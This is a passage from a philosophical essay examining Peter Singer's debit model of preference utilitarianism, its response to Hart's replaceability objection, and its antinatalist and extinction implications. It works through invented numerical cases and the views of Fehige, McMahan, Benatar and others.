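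These two cases do not favour the debit model over the credit model, since a credit-model utilitarian can say that the healthy child would have had a higher positive score. They do show what Singer gains from a ledger, because the debit model lets him compare a child with the one who might have been born in its place without implying that it is good to add a happy person to the world. The model therefore avoids much of McMahan's complaint that Singer moved from cases in which someone will be born either way to cases in which the alternative is that no one is born.

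### The threshold of 1993 and the addition of 2011

In 1993 Singer concluded that the ledger "will not do", because even a very happy person has some unsatisfied desires, and so the ledger counted against creating her. He suggested a possible repair: setting a level of satisfaction, somewhat short of complete, that is enough to overcome the debit opened by creating someone. This might be the level below which a life is no longer worth living from the point of view of the person living it. He admitted that the solution seemed "a little ad hoc", but thought a plausible version of preference utilitarianism might include it.

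Singer did not give a formula, and the obvious ones have problems. The simplest gives every new life an allowance, *c*, equal to the amount of frustration in a life that is only just worth living. A life with frustrated preferences of total strength *F* then scores *c* − *F*. Let *c* be 50. A miserable child with an *F* of 90 scores −40, as intended. But a happy child with an *F* of 10 scores +40, so having happy children is good again. The model therefore loses the procreation asymmetry. It also loses its answer to Hart, because a successor now adds positive value that could offset the victim's loss.

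To prevent this, Singer could cap the score at zero, so that every life above the threshold is neutral. The miserable child still scores −40 and the happy one now scores 0, which restores the asymmetry. But the cap removes the explanation of why Parfit's second woman acts wrongly. Her child and the healthy child she could have had by waiting are both above the threshold, so both score 0, and she seems to have done nothing wrong by not waiting.

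A more complicated rule could use the threshold to decide whether to have a child at all and the full balance to decide which child to have. This rule gives the right verdicts but scores the same life in two ways. Singer would also have to avoid applying the threshold to killing. Otherwise the debit left by a fortunate victim's wish to live could fall within the amount the threshold allows, and the people whose lives had gone best would have the least protection. His wording does confine the threshold to the creation of new beings, but he doesn't give a reason for treating the same frustration so differently in the two cases, and a preference utilitarian should have one.

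In 1993, Singer also compared life to a journey in which people invest more hope and effort as they go. He warned readers not to take either this metaphor or the ledger too literally.

By 2011 Singer had dropped the threshold. He kept the ledger, which he now called the debit model, and raised the same objection to it, but he answered the objection by adding a second kind of value. The value of satisfying preferences depends on whose preferences they are, but he suggested that some things may be good whether or not anyone prefers them. Candidates include happiness, love, friendship and knowledge. A life can then be good overall even if its preferences leave a small debit.

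This is a better repair than the threshold because it does not change the scores of preferences to avoid one unwelcome result. It also gives the engineer a reason to take up the cello and the farmer a reason to replace the pig. But the new value lies outside the ledger, whose entries can never rise above zero, and the ledger is what is supposed to protect persons. McMahan notes that Singer acknowledged this in 2011, when he wrote that an objection to the debit view is also an objection to his attempt to show that persons are not replaceable.

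### Fehige's antifrustrationism

The German philosopher Christoph Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, defends the same scoring without the ledger metaphor. He assumes that how good a world is depends only on the preferences in it and whether they are satisfied or frustrated. He concludes that, other things being equal, having a preference and satisfying it is as good as not having the preference, and calls this view *antifrustrationism*.

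Antifrustrationism is the claim that the first two rows of the table should contain the same number. If we also assume that a frustrated preference is worse than none, we get the debit model. The name "antifrustrationism" suits Singer's ledger too, because maximising the score on the debit model in effect means minimising frustration. Hart's description of preference utilitarians as people who want to maximise satisfaction no longer fits them once new preferences are involved.

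Fehige's formulation is more careful than Singer's in one way. He compares complete outcomes, so he does not have to say that a preference is a debt from the moment it appears, and the case of the man who waits forty years raises no special difficulty for him. Singer's picture suggests that wanting something is already a misfortune. Many people who enjoy looking forward to a holiday would disagree, but their objection does not apply to Fehige.

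Singer and Fehige argued separately for the same scoring, but they knew something of each other's work, so their agreement adds little to the arguments themselves. Fehige's paper appeared in Fehige and Wessels (1998), *Preferences*, a collection based on a conference held in Saarbrücken and Saarlouis in June 1992. Singer, Hare and McMahan contributed to the same symposium on possible preferences, and most of the book's contributors had met beforehand to discuss and revise their papers.

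The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024) groups preference-based views with Buddhist and Epicurean ones as "minimalist" accounts of value. It contrasts them with "good minus bad" views, on which positive goods can offset bads. The debit model is a minimalist account, while the credit model is a "good minus bad" view.

Fehige and Singer also ended up using the scoring for different purposes. Fehige and Wessels write in their preface that morality is in essence all about welfare, and welfare all about preferences. They admit that some now regard this belief as unsound and old-fashioned. For someone who holds it, the debit column fully measures how good a world is. Singer held something close to that belief when he first answered Hart, but by 2011 he was using the ledger for only one of two kinds of value.

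## Could a more satisfied successor make up for the killing?

Singer's answer to Hart has to work even when the successor does far better than the victim would have done. Figures make this easier to check. Here the victim in the standard replacement case is called Ada and is forty. For now, only preferences count. The figures for Ada and the variations on her case are invented, because Singer gives none, and the arithmetic applies his scoring rule to cases he does not discuss.

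### Ada and her successor

Ada's present preferences have a total strength of 100. They include her wish to go on living and many smaller wishes, and she has not yet satisfied any of them. If she lives, she will satisfy all but 10 of the 100. She will also form new preferences with a total strength of 60 and satisfy all but 5 of these. If someone kills her tonight, all 100 go unsatisfied and the 60 never form. The successor will have preferences with a total strength of 1,000 over her lifetime and will satisfy all but 10.

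| Outcome | Satisfied | Frustrated | Credit model | Debit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada lives | 90 + 55 = 145 | 10 + 5 = 15 | +130 | −15 |
| The successor takes her place | 990 | 100 + 10 = 110 | +880 | −110 |

On the credit model, replacing Ada is better by 750. A much less fortunate successor would be enough to make up for the killing. Her satisfied preferences would only have to exceed her frustrated ones by 230 to bring the total up to 130, which is what Ada would have produced alone.

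On the debit model, replacing Ada is worse than letting her live by 95. This is the 90 preferences Ada would have satisfied, plus the 10 that her successor fails to satisfy, minus the 5 later disappointments that Ada escapes by dying. The successor's 990 satisfied preferences do not count. If she satisfied a million instead, the score for replacement would still be −110. If she satisfied every preference she ever had, the score would be −100, and a thousand more successors who did the same would not change it. So if Singer is right about how to score a new preference, no amount of satisfaction in new lives makes up for killing Ada, and Hart's objection fails.

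In the table, however, killing Ada and creating nobody scores −100, which is better than killing her and creating a successor with a few disappointments. On the debit model, then, creating a successor makes the outcome slightly worse, or at best leaves it unchanged. This is odd, because most people who think a successor makes any difference to a murder would expect it to make the murder slightly less bad.

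The credit model is odd in its own way because it treats wanting more as an advantage. The successor comes out ahead partly because she wants ten times as much as Ada does now, and she would do so just as easily if most of her 1,000 units were satisfied wishes about pebbles. Mark Bernstein, another philosopher who commented on Singer's chapter in 2011, had a general misgiving that applies here. He thought satisfying a desire is good only if the desire deserves to be satisfied, and that satisfying an unworthy one does no good for the person who has it or for the world. Singer replied that he would need to hear more about what makes a desire unworthy. Bernstein's restriction would stop the pebble wishes from counting as credit, but it would not protect Ada from being replaced by a successor whose 1,000 units of desire were all for worthwhile things.

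### Cancelling a debit and outweighing it

Something might make up for an unsatisfied preference in two ways. It might cancel the debit by satisfying the preference that created it, or outweigh the debit by leaving it in place but producing something elsewhere that matters more.

A successor cannot cancel Ada's debits because, as Delon observes in *Un Singer peut-il en remplacer un autre ?* (2016), a new person cancels only the debits that her own preferences created. If Ada wanted to learn Portuguese and her successor learns it, the successor cancels her own debit but leaves Ada's in place.

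Hart's objection was about outweighing, and his review included a case that doesn't involve creating anyone. In Hart's example, as Delon quotes him, ten people who want to live can survive only if one person who also wants to live dies, and preference utilitarianism would support killing the one. Presumably it would weigh the preferences only by their number and intensity, not by what they were about. The survival of the ten outweighs the one's debit but doesn't cancel it, because he still doesn't get what he wanted.

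The debit model also favors killing one person to save ten. If all eleven people have Ada's figures, letting the ten die scores −1,015 and killing the one scores −250, because the ten go on to satisfy preferences they already have, which prevents debits that would otherwise stand. Hart concluded from such cases that persons are, in a sense, mere receptacles for preference utilitarians too. This seems hasty, because nothing is lost when a receptacle breaks if its contents can be moved to another, whereas the death of the one is a loss that the debit model counts in full. Hart showed that preference utilitarians will sometimes sacrifice a person, but he needed the credit model to show that they will also replace one.

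Bernstein tried to close this gap by imagining a successor who is "virtually my clone", who can exist only after Bernstein's death, and who will satisfy more of his preferences than Bernstein would have done. He asked what principled reason a preference utilitarian who accepts the total view could have for rejecting this replacement. He said he chose a near-clone to get round Singer's reply to Hart, but did not explain how this would help. Singer said he did not see why the genome mattered.

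Perhaps it matters because a near-copy would want many of the same things. Some of the clone's achievements might then cancel the original's debits as well as the clone's own. Suppose, contrary to the table's assumption, that 30 of Ada's 100 are wishes that anyone could fulfil for her, such as the wish that her brother should never be lonely. A clone who shared her concerns might fulfil all of these. Ada's debit would then fall from 100 to 70, and the total, including the clone's own 10, would be −80. This is better than −110 but still much worse than −15, because Ada's other wishes are about what she herself will do and live to see.

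A clone could satisfy those wishes only by being Ada, and Persson gives a reason to doubt that even a perfect likeness of someone would be the same person. He imagines that the particles that originally made up his body come together on a distant planet to form a being just like him, so that there are now two. He cannot be identical to both, and if he is identical to either, he thinks it is the one made of his original particles. Philosophers who think that memory and character matter more than particles will reject that last conclusion. But an ordinary clone has a weaker claim to be the original person than either of Persson's two beings, since it is only an identical twin born later.

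Singer answered Bernstein by applying the debit model, without discussing identity. He argued that satisfying a successor's preferences leaves no surplus to compensate for thwarting those of someone who already existed. On that model, this is correct however satisfied the successor is.

### A successor who already exists

The answer works only while the successor's preferences are still to be created. Suppose instead that the successor, Bea, already exists and has unsatisfied preferences with a total strength of 1,000. She will die tonight unless she receives Ada's heart. If she gets it, she will satisfy all but 10 of that total. Sparing Ada now scores −15 for Ada and −1,000 for Bea, a total of −1,015. Killing Ada scores −100 for Ada and −10 for Bea, a total of −110. Satisfying Bea's preferences still adds no credit, but leaving them unsatisfied creates a debit of 1,000, and killing Ada prevents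 990 of it.

Zuolo's objection about stronger preferences applies to cases like this one. He aims it mainly at the second edition of *Practical Ethics*, which he considers the most coherent attempt to base the argument on preferences alone, and he concludes that Singer has not solved the old utilitarian problem of how to prohibit secret killings. Bea's case supports his conclusion. Singer can fairly reply that he never claimed an absolute prohibition, since his principle always allowed contrary preferences to outweigh the victim's. But many people who would accept one death to prevent ten would not let a surgeon take a healthy woman's heart because another woman wants to live more intensely. To agree with them, Singer has to fall back on Hare's everyday rules, which were also the hedonist's only argument against secret killings.

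Bea's case also provides a way round the objection to replacement. Suppose that a doctor creates Bea knowing that she will one day need Ada's heart, and that a colleague will have to decide whether to take it. The outcome scores −15 if Bea never exists and −110 if she exists and the colleague kills Ada for her, so creating Bea is wrong. But by the time the colleague has to decide, Bea has preferences of her own. If their total strength is *p* and she has not yet satisfied any of them, sparing Ada scores −15 − *p*, while killing her still scores −110, assuming that Ada's figures have not changed. Once *p* passes 95, the colleague should kill Ada, even though the doctor was wrong to create Bea.

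This is not a contradiction. Someone who makes two promises she cannot both keep also does wrong at the start and must then do the best she can. But the debit model therefore condemns replacement only when the killing comes first, or when the same decision covers both steps. Anyone determined to replace Ada could create the successor, wait, and then ask what a preference utilitarian ought to do. The prior existence view has the same weakness, because Bea's interests count once she exists.

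The preferences weighed against the victim's need not belong to anyone whose life is at stake. In Frey's example, millions of people want somebody dead, and Frey claimed that he could wipe out the victim's debit simply by taking everyone's desires seriously. Strictly, the hostile desires would outweigh the debit rather than wipe it out, since the victim's wish to live stays unsatisfied, but this distinction doesn't help the victim.

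On the debit model, killing Ada makes the total worse by 85, the difference between −100 and −15. If strangers each want her dead with a strength of only 0.01, 8,500 of them exactly offset this loss, and one more makes killing her the better outcome. The credit model requires more than 11,500 strangers. Satisfying each stranger's wish makes a difference of 0.02 on that model, because it turns a negative entry into a positive one. But the loss from killing Ada rises to 230, partly because the credit model also counts preferences she would later form and satisfy. Ada is therefore safer on the credit model when the preferences against her belong to people who already exist, even though Singer introduced the debit model to protect people like her.

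Besides his everyday rules against sadistic desires, Singer can count only informed and calm preferences, which would exclude hatred based on lies. But as he admitted, what we count as good for someone may then be quite different from what that person thinks is good, however hard we try to inform him. This restriction also would not exclude every hostile preference. Ada's neighbours might calmly and correctly expect a better view once her house is gone, and mildly prefer that she were gone too.

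Frey also distinguished between giving a desire less weight and excluding it, a distinction the ledger cannot represent. Someone who gives certain desires less weight than others must explain how much less and why. But when people consider a rape, they leave the rapist's desire out altogether. Bernstein's idea that some desires deserve no satisfaction would explain this, whereas for Singer every desire counts at the fundamental level. Singer could accept a version of Bernstein's idea and keep the rest of the debit model, but knowing how strong each preference is would no longer be enough.

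### Killing without a successor

In the table, sparing Ada is better because she will get 90 of the 100 things she now wants and suffer only 5 new disappointments. With different figures, killing her can score better even with no successor and no rival. This happens whenever she would face more than 100 frustrations by living on, since killing her tonight can frustrate at most 100 wants.

A miserable future would have this effect. If an illness will give Ada new frustrated preferences with a strength of 150, living would give her a score of −160. Given Uniacke's earlier point about preferences that would have gone unsatisfied anyway, Singer's argument already seems to give people with bad prospects less protection. Many people would agree that an early death might be better for someone facing such an illness, but they would leave the decision to her.

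Ada does not have to be miserable, however. Suppose that she will live to ninety and keep starting new projects. She will satisfy 90 of her present preferences, as before, and will form new ones with a total strength of 400. She will satisfy 305 of these and leave 95 unsatisfied when she dies, including the wish to see how her latest project turns out. Her frustrated preferences then total 105. On the debit model, living to ninety scores −105 and being killed at forty scores −100. On the credit model, living to ninety scores +290. Her life is enviable by ordinary standards, but on the debit model it is slightly worse for her than dying fifty years earlier.

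This is because a natural death thwarts plans just as a killing does. If the debits of a murder victim remain after death, then so do those of someone who dies of old age. Ada's protection therefore depends on the difference between what she would leave undone if she were killed now and everything she would fail to get if she lived on, including what she would leave undone at the end. That protection is strong in mid-life for someone who gradually completes her projects and wants nothing new, but someone who will be as eager at ninety as she was at forty may have none.

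Singer's other metaphor, life as an uncertain journey, has a similar gap. Delon recounts Singer's example of a mountaineer preparing for an expedition to Nepal, in which preventing the trip becomes worse as the preparations advance. This captures what is bad about stopping someone halfway. But it compares an interrupted journey with a completed one, and many people have already prepared for their next journey by the time they complete one.

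Singer could say that the choice should be Ada's, and that if she knew all this she would still want the longer life. That is surely true, but her wish to live is already in the ledger as part of the 100, so this reply would count it twice. A better reply would be that if Ada wants the life ahead of her, including its disappointments, then her preference is about that life as a whole, and it makes little sense to count the disappointments against it one by one. This would remove the problem, but it would replace the ledger with a single question about which life she prefers. Singer would then need a new reply to Hart, because a successor could prefer her own life just as strongly.

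### Removing the wish to live beforehand

If Ada's preferences protect her, a killer might try to remove them first. Suppose he slips her a drug that painlessly erases all 100, then kills her an hour later, before she forms new ones. Whether this avoids the debit depends on what happens to an entry when its preference disappears unsatisfied.

If the entry disappears too, Ada dies with no outstanding debits. Drugging and killing her then scores 0, which is better than the −15 for leaving her alone.

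But Singer already has to keep debits open after death, and the same rule would keep Ada's open after the drug. On this view the drug causes the harm, leaving a debit of 100, and the killing adds nothing. This also fits McMahan's case of the student who is worse off for losing her ambition to a head injury. But people lose preferences all the time without any injury. A boy who longs to be a train driver but no longer cares about trains at fifteen would have a debit that nothing could ever cancel, though few people would think he had lost anything.

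Ada may differ from the boy in having a further preference. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* considers a pill that would make a happy person with a fulfilling life abandon their most important desires and attachments, including their goals, career and loved ones, in return for greater experienced well-being over their lifetime and perhaps more satisfied desires. The essay suggests that taking the pill could still be worse for someone who would rather stay true to what they care about now. Ada presumably has a wish of this kind, and the drug thwarts it by taking effect, even though she then forgets it. The boy never wanted to go on wanting trains for the rest of his life, so his change of mind thwarts no preference.

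This explains why the drug wrongs Ada but growing up does not wrong the boy, but the resulting debit is only as large as her wish not to be tampered with. If that wish accounts for 12 of her 100 and the rest lapse, drugging and killing her scores −12, which is better than −15. The calculation no longer includes her wish to live, which was supposed to make her irreplaceable.

Singer might appeal again to the preferences people would have if they were informed and calm. If the drug has clouded Ada's mind, then with a clear head she would want to live, and her case is like that of Carruthers's depressed David. But the drug could leave her lucid and indifferent to her future. We would then have to decide whether to go by her preferences before the drug or after it. The natural choice is before, because nobody should benefit from having tampered with her. A debit would then remain if someone else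 removed the preference without permission, but lapse if its owner gave it up for her own reasons. Singer could add this rule to his model, but it makes the debit depend on how a preference was lost and who removed it, which is odd in a theory that judges actions by how far people get what they want.

### Singer's answers to Francis and Bernstein

Singer told Bernstein that new satisfactions do not compensate, but in the same exchange he gave a different-sounding answer to the philosopher Leslie Francis. Francis complained that he had not explained how the debit view works. Utilitarians normally allow greater credits to override a debit, so other satisfactions might outweigh an unsatisfied preference even if nobody can cancel it. She argued that Singer had answered only part of Hart's objection unless debits have some kind of absolute weight, which she found implausible.

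Singer agreed that credits can outweigh debits. He had meant only that creating a being with an equally good life does not balance the harm of thwarting the victim's preferences about the future. He thought this was enough to defeat the replaceability argument as people apply it to animals raised for food. But he granted that it did not rule out killing one being so that another "with a much better life" could replace it.

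If a much better life means one with more satisfied preferences, the two answers conflict. Bernstein had asked about that kind of successor, and Singer's reason for rejecting the exchange did not depend on how many preferences the successor would satisfy. On the ledger, a better life can only leave a smaller debit. Making the life of Ada's successor perfect raises the total from −110 to −100, which is still far below −15.

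Singer cannot have meant that a successor's life is much better because of the credits in other people's lives, though that reading would be one way to reconcile the answers. A successor who became a great surgeon might save hundreds of patients, and the debits she prevented could easily outweigh Ada's, but this would be just as true if the surgeon's own life were wretched.

Singer's answers to Bernstein and Francis are consistent if he was thinking of happiness or some other good that does not consist in satisfying preferences, as the third edition allows. Suppose we could measure happiness and preferences on the same scale, and Ada has 200 units of happiness ahead of her. Sparing her then scores 200 − 15, or 185. Killing her and creating a successor with the same 200 units scores only 90, so an equally good life does not make up for the killing. A successor with 300 units raises the score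 to 190, slightly more than sparing Ada. Singer could therefore tell Bernstein that satisfied preferences never compensate and tell Francis that a much better life might. His reply to Bernstein supports this reading, since he also said that the debit view had problems and that he was now more open to things being good independently of anyone's present preferences.

On this reading, though, Singer concedes much of what Hart wanted. A successor whose life is good enough in some other way can outweigh a person's wish to live. Unlike pigs, persons are protected against replacement by their equals, but not by someone much better off. Delon makes the general point that, for any utilitarian, persons are never absolutely irreplaceable.

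Persson had noticed a related difficulty in the second edition, where Singer wrote that the value of creating and satisfying a desire depends on whether "the experience as a whole" will be desirable. Persson thought this sounded like classical utilitarianism and found it hard to reconcile with the moral ledger. His doubt is well founded, because a satisfied new preference scores zero on the ledger whether the experience is delightful or dull, but a delightful one should score more than zero if value depends on the whole experience. In the third edition, Singer judges the experience by the longstanding preferences of the person who has it. That works for Ada, who has such preferences, but a successor has none before she exists. Her enjoyment must therefore either count for nothing, as the answer to Bernstein implies, or count in its own right, as the answer to Francis seems to require.

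## Does the ledger imply that no one should be born?

Singer names one "serious objection" to the debit model, which concerns creating people rather than killing them. On this model, even the best life leaves a small debit, so it would be wrong, other things being equal, to have a child who will be very happy and get nearly everything she wants. This is a form of antinatalism, the view that it is wrong, or at least bad, to bring anyone into existence.

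The words "other things being equal" matter, because parents have preferences too. Suppose a woman's wish for a child has a strength of 30, and the child will leave preferences with a strength of 10 unsatisfied. (These figures, like Ada's, are invented.) Having the child seems to reduce the unsatisfied total by 20. But the child will probably grow up to want a child of her own just as strongly. If she has none, the total is 40, compared with 30 if her mother had stayed childless. If she has one, the same problem arises in the next generation. Whenever the family line ends, the total is 30 plus another 10 for each descendant. So the mother's wish justifies the birth only if her child will care much less about having children, or if we ignore everyone who comes after that child.

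A birth can also be good on the ledger because of what the child does for others. Ajantaival (2023) points out in *Minimalist views of wellbeing* that a life can be worth living for its effects on other people even if nothing is good in itself. A doctor may prevent far more frustration than her own life adds. But she can do this only because other people already have unsatisfied wants, so her usefulness is no reason for there to be any people at all.

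### Three universes

Singer asks readers to compare two universes. The Nonsentient Universe never contains any sentient life. The Peopled Universe contains several billion self-aware beings who fall in love, bring up children and do meaningful work. They look after their forests and animals, and their literature and music are as good as Shakespeare's and Mozart's. They prevent or relieve many kinds of suffering, but they are mortal and cannot satisfy all their desires.

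On the ledger, the Nonsentient Universe scores 0 and the Peopled Universe scores below 0. Singer also describes a Happy Sheep Universe, where sheep graze on plentiful grass, raise their lambs and die swiftly without suffering. He meant it as a difficulty for hedonists, but Kazez uses it to compare ways of valuing preferences. If satisfied preferences add value, the Peopled Universe ranks first, the sheep second and the Nonsentient Universe last, because sheep can have fewer preferences than people. The debit model ranks the Nonsentient Universe first and the Peopled Universe last. The sheep presumably still come second, since they want little beyond grass and company, usually get it, and have no plans that dying would cut short.

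Singer finds it obvious that both inhabited universes are better than the empty one, though he admits that it is hard to find an argument that would persuade someone who denies it. His claim is only about these imagined universes, and he thinks the actual universe may contain more misery than happiness. He also grants that a preference utilitarian could "bite the bullet" and say that the Nonsentient Universe is as good as the Peopled Universe, explaining our reluctance to agree by our evolved instinct to reproduce and care for our offspring.

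A preference utilitarian who uses the debit model must say that the empty universe is better, because the two universes would be equally good only if the people satisfied every desire, and Singer has stipulated that they do not. The evolutionary explanation may explain why we want human beings to exist, but it does not so easily explain why someone would prefer a world of contented sheep to an empty one. Evolution presumably also gave us our dislike of going without what we want, so anyone who distrusts evolved reactions should be just as suspicious of the evidence for debits.

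### Whether anyone's life can go well on the ledger

McMahan traces the antinatalist conclusion to a mistake about the value of satisfying desires. People begin life with no desires, and only as they mature do they develop categorical desires, which give them reasons to go on living. If satisfying each of these only cancels a debit, then on a theory that counts only preferences, lives can be bad or neutral but not good, and no one's life could be worth living. McMahan concludes that satisfying a new categorical desire must be a positive good for the person who has it. If so, he adds, it should also be a good when we create the person who will have the desire.

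A defender of the ledger could reply that zero is the top of the scale, so a life that scores −10 could be very good, just as an examiner who only deducts marks might give a brilliant essay −2. We can then use the ledger to rank lives, but this does not help with births. Someone deciding whether to have a child must compare the child's life with no life, which scores 0, whereas the examiner never has to compare an essay with one that nobody wrote. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, suggests that zero should mark the point above which a life is worth living. On that reading, one weak unsatisfied wish makes an otherwise perfect life not worth living, unless Singer moves the zero point, as he tried to do with his threshold in 1993.

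McMahan's second reason is that people achieve their aims and then need new ones, as the retired engineer did when she took up the cello. One of Hemmerich's cases supports him. Anna is depressed and has lost every desire except to lie in bed all day, which she does. On the debit model she scores 0, the best possible score. Singer could reply that the illness left a debit for every desire it destroyed, as the head injury did when it destroyed the student's ambition to become a doctor. But if Anna had never wanted anything more than to lie in bed, her life would still seem to lack a great deal, and no debit would account for that.

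McMahan also holds that striving for things is part of a good life. He takes Bertrand Russell's remark about people who can gratify every whim to show that lacking something one wants need not be a privation. This is true of a climber halfway up a mountain, who would refuse a helicopter ride to the top. But she wants to climb, so she is already getting much of what she wants, and the debit model can allow for that.

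A scientist looking for a cure is a harder case, because she would gladly accept the cure from someone else today. If she searches all her life and fails, her life may still be better than if she had never cared about the disease. Neither the debit model nor the credit model can explain this, because her frustrated ambition gets a negative score on both. If the search made her life better, it did so for some reason other than satisfying her desire, so this case does not show that satisfaction is a positive good.

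Singer has not answered these arguments in detail. In *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, which introduces the issue containing McMahan's article, Singer (2025) granted that McMahan "ably indicates the difficulties" of Singer's mixed position from 2011, and invited younger philosophers to reply to his critics for him.

### The wish for new desires

One reply on Singer's behalf is that people want to have new desires, so acquiring them satisfies a wish they already have. McMahan answers that this deprives the preference-based account of its content and tacitly replaces it with another account. He mentions two such wishes, and his answer works better against one than the other.

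The first is the wish to go on having a good life, which came up in the example of the engineer's cello. McMahan is right about this wish, because anyone who means more by a good life than getting what they already want is relying on some other theory of what is good for them.

The second, the wish to develop new desires and satisfy them, has definite content. A bored teenager may want to find something to care about, and a widower may hope to fall in love again. McMahan asks what reason they would have to want this if satisfying the new desires would not be good for them. But preference utilitarians do not usually ask people to justify what they want. If someone's wish about pebbles counts, so does the widower's hope, provided that he would still have it when informed and calm, as most people would. Appealing to this second wish therefore does not make the theory empty.

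The wish for new desires does little to answer the antinatalist, however. The widower's hope of falling in love is itself a preference, so fulfilling it only cancels another debit. It gives him a reason to look for someone, but it cannot raise his score above zero. A child who has not been conceived has no such hope. Including the wish for new desires makes the ledger a better guide for people who already exist, but it doesn't change what the ledger implies about births.

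### If satisfying a new desire is a benefit

McMahan's alternative has difficulties too. Hemmerich, who rejects the debit model, argues that if every new satisfied desire is a benefit, an adult could improve her life by coming to want 1 + 1 to equal 2, or to live past the age of five. *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (Dietz 2023) quotes a similar case from Fehige, in which someone paints the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red. Fehige doubts that this does her a favour. McMahan can exclude most of these cases because he claims positive value only for categorical desires, which give people a reason to stay alive, and wanting 1 + 1 to equal 2 gives no one such a reason. His version is therefore less vulnerable to these objections than the credit model, which counts every satisfied desire.

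Singer could also accept that creating and satisfying new desires benefits people who exist, or will exist anyway, but deny that this gives us a reason to create anyone. McMahan considers this option and rejects it because it would bring back the prior existence view, which has difficulty explaining why it is wrong to conceive a child who will be miserable.

Dietz looks for a subtler version, although he is writing about new desires in existing people. In his example, a hypnotist makes someone want to own *The Song of Roland* and then buys her a copy. On the proposal Dietz finds most promising, the wish does not count from the hypnotist's point of view while he is deciding whether to implant it. It does count for a bystander who knows the hypnosis is coming and orders the book in advance, because the bystander does not control whether the wish will exist. Dietz thinks this proposal has serious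 drawbacks, including that how well someone's life goes would depend on who was judging it and when.

Applied to having children, it would mean that prospective parents should ignore the preferences their child would satisfy. If they also ignored the preferences the child would fail to satisfy, they would have no reason to avoid conceiving a miserable child. If they counted those unsatisfied preferences, every child would again make the total worse. With or without Singer's bookkeeping metaphor, the antinatalist conclusion therefore follows from any theory that counts only preferences, treats a new person's unsatisfied preferences as a reason against creating her, and does not let her satisfied ones make up for them.

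### Accepting the conclusion

Fehige accepts the conclusion that no one should be born. Dietz and Hemmerich both report that he is willing to regard any life with an unsatisfied desire as worse than never having been born. His position is consistent, and objecting only that its conclusion is gloomy does not refute it. But Kate's tree, like the pebbles, supports Fehige's premise only for desires that play no part in a person's life. Dietz adds that many reasons for doubting the value of implanted desires have nothing to do with pessimism. People who object to hypnosis usually want to protect what they already care about, and they do not think that caring about things is a misfortune.

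Others defend the conclusion by arguing that satisfaction is only relief, a view Ajantaival describes in several forms. Epicureans held that the pleasure of getting what we want is the removal of a lack, and that no pleasure is greater than freedom from all pain. Lukas Gloor's *tranquilism* holds that an experience is bad for us only to the extent that we crave some change in it. On these views, nothing is wrong with the Nonsentient Universe, because it contains no one who needs relief.

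If Singer adopted this defence, he would lose his argument against killing. Gloor counts dreamless sleep and even unconsciousness as optimal because nobody in those states craves anything. Gloor therefore could not say that a painless death during sleep makes the victim's own condition worse. Ajantaival points out that antifrustrationism can count a premature death as bad, because dying early leaves preferences frustrated. But if a preference can remain frustrated after the person who held it has stopped wanting anything, satisfying it must do more than bring relief.

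Hemmerich's case of Beth raises the same difficulty without a death. Beth is in prison and badly wants to be free. She could escape through a tunnel, with a small risk of failure, or take a pill that would certainly and permanently remove her wish for freedom. If satisfaction is only relief, she should take the pill, which Hemmerich thinks absurd. Singer could avoid this result by keeping Beth's debit open after the pill, as he has to keep debits open after death, but he would then have to defend the ledger without the idea of relief.

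Ajantaival also attacks the assumption that goods can make up for bads. If they always can, enough bliss could make a life with recurring periods of unbearable agony better than a completely untroubled one. Many people would reject this, but they could still hold that a good life easily makes up for a few disappointments, even though nothing makes up for agony. To show that every birth is bad, a defender of the ledger needs the stronger claim that nothing in a life makes up even for its disappointments.

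### How Benatar's argument differs

The philosopher David Benatar reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He holds that for people who exist, pain is bad and pleasure is good. The absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is not bad unless it deprives someone. He concludes that never existing has an advantage over any life that contains pain, and no disadvantage, because nobody is deprived of the pleasures.

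For Benatar, pleasure is a real good and not a return to zero. If two people suffer equally and one enjoys more pleasure, her life is better. McMahan's complaint that nobody could have any well-being therefore does not apply to him. Benatar could agree with McMahan that satisfying a desire is a positive good and still say that no one loses this good by never existing. (Dietz notes that Benatar is also willing to accept Fehige's conclusion, so he does not rely on a single argument.)

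Someone might follow Henry Salt and refuse to say that anything is good or bad for those who never exist, and so reject Benatar's claim about absent pain. This would not refute Fehige, because he asks how good a whole world is and need not claim that an empty one is good for anybody.

### From births to extinction

Even if it is bad to create people, it does not follow that it is good to kill those who already exist. Benatar distinguishes between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing, and thinks that a life must be much worse to be not worth continuing than to be not worth starting. The debit model supports a similar distinction. Before conception there are no preferences to thwart, whereas killing someone usually leaves more of her preferences unsatisfied than letting her live, though there are exceptions in Ada's case.

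The case is different when a killing also prevents births. Suppose everyone alive has Ada's original figures, and 30 of each person's 100 is a wish for descendants, which is satisfied if people keep having children. Each later generation is the same size as this one, and each of its members leaves 10 unsatisfied. Each member of the last generation leaves another 30 unsatisfied because nobody comes after them.

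| Outcome | Score for each person now alive, including later generations |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies painlessly tonight | −100 |
| Everyone lives out their life, but no one has children | −45 |
| *n* more generations follow | −45 − 10*n* |

On the ledger, the best outcome is for everyone to live out their life and have no children. Humanity should therefore die out gradually, and no one should be killed if people will stop having children anyway. But suppose they will not stop, and someone has the power to kill everyone painlessly in their sleep. Five more generations would score −95, which is better than killing everyone, but six would score −105, which is worse. On these figures, that person should kill everyone if humanity would otherwise last for six more generations. Other figures would change the number of generations, but as long as each generation adds more than some fixed amount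 to the debits, killing everyone will eventually score better than letting humanity continue.

People's wish that humanity should survive does not prevent this. The wish counts, and it could be much stronger than 30, but it is a fixed amount, and enough later births would exceed it. Singer could reply that any real attempt would be violent and terrifying, would probably fail, and would leave behind billions of animals with wants of their own. These are good reasons never to try, but like his reasons against secret killings, they concern what would happen in practice and do not apply to the case as described.

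A theory that was neutral about creating people would not have this result. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* says that such theories would probably give relatively less priority to preventing extinction, a much milder conclusion. The debit model instead treats almost every birth as a loss. Singer introduced it to rule out replacing people like Ada, but it would give a killer a stronger case for killing her if he could make sure that nobody came after her.

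## Adding value that does not depend on preferences

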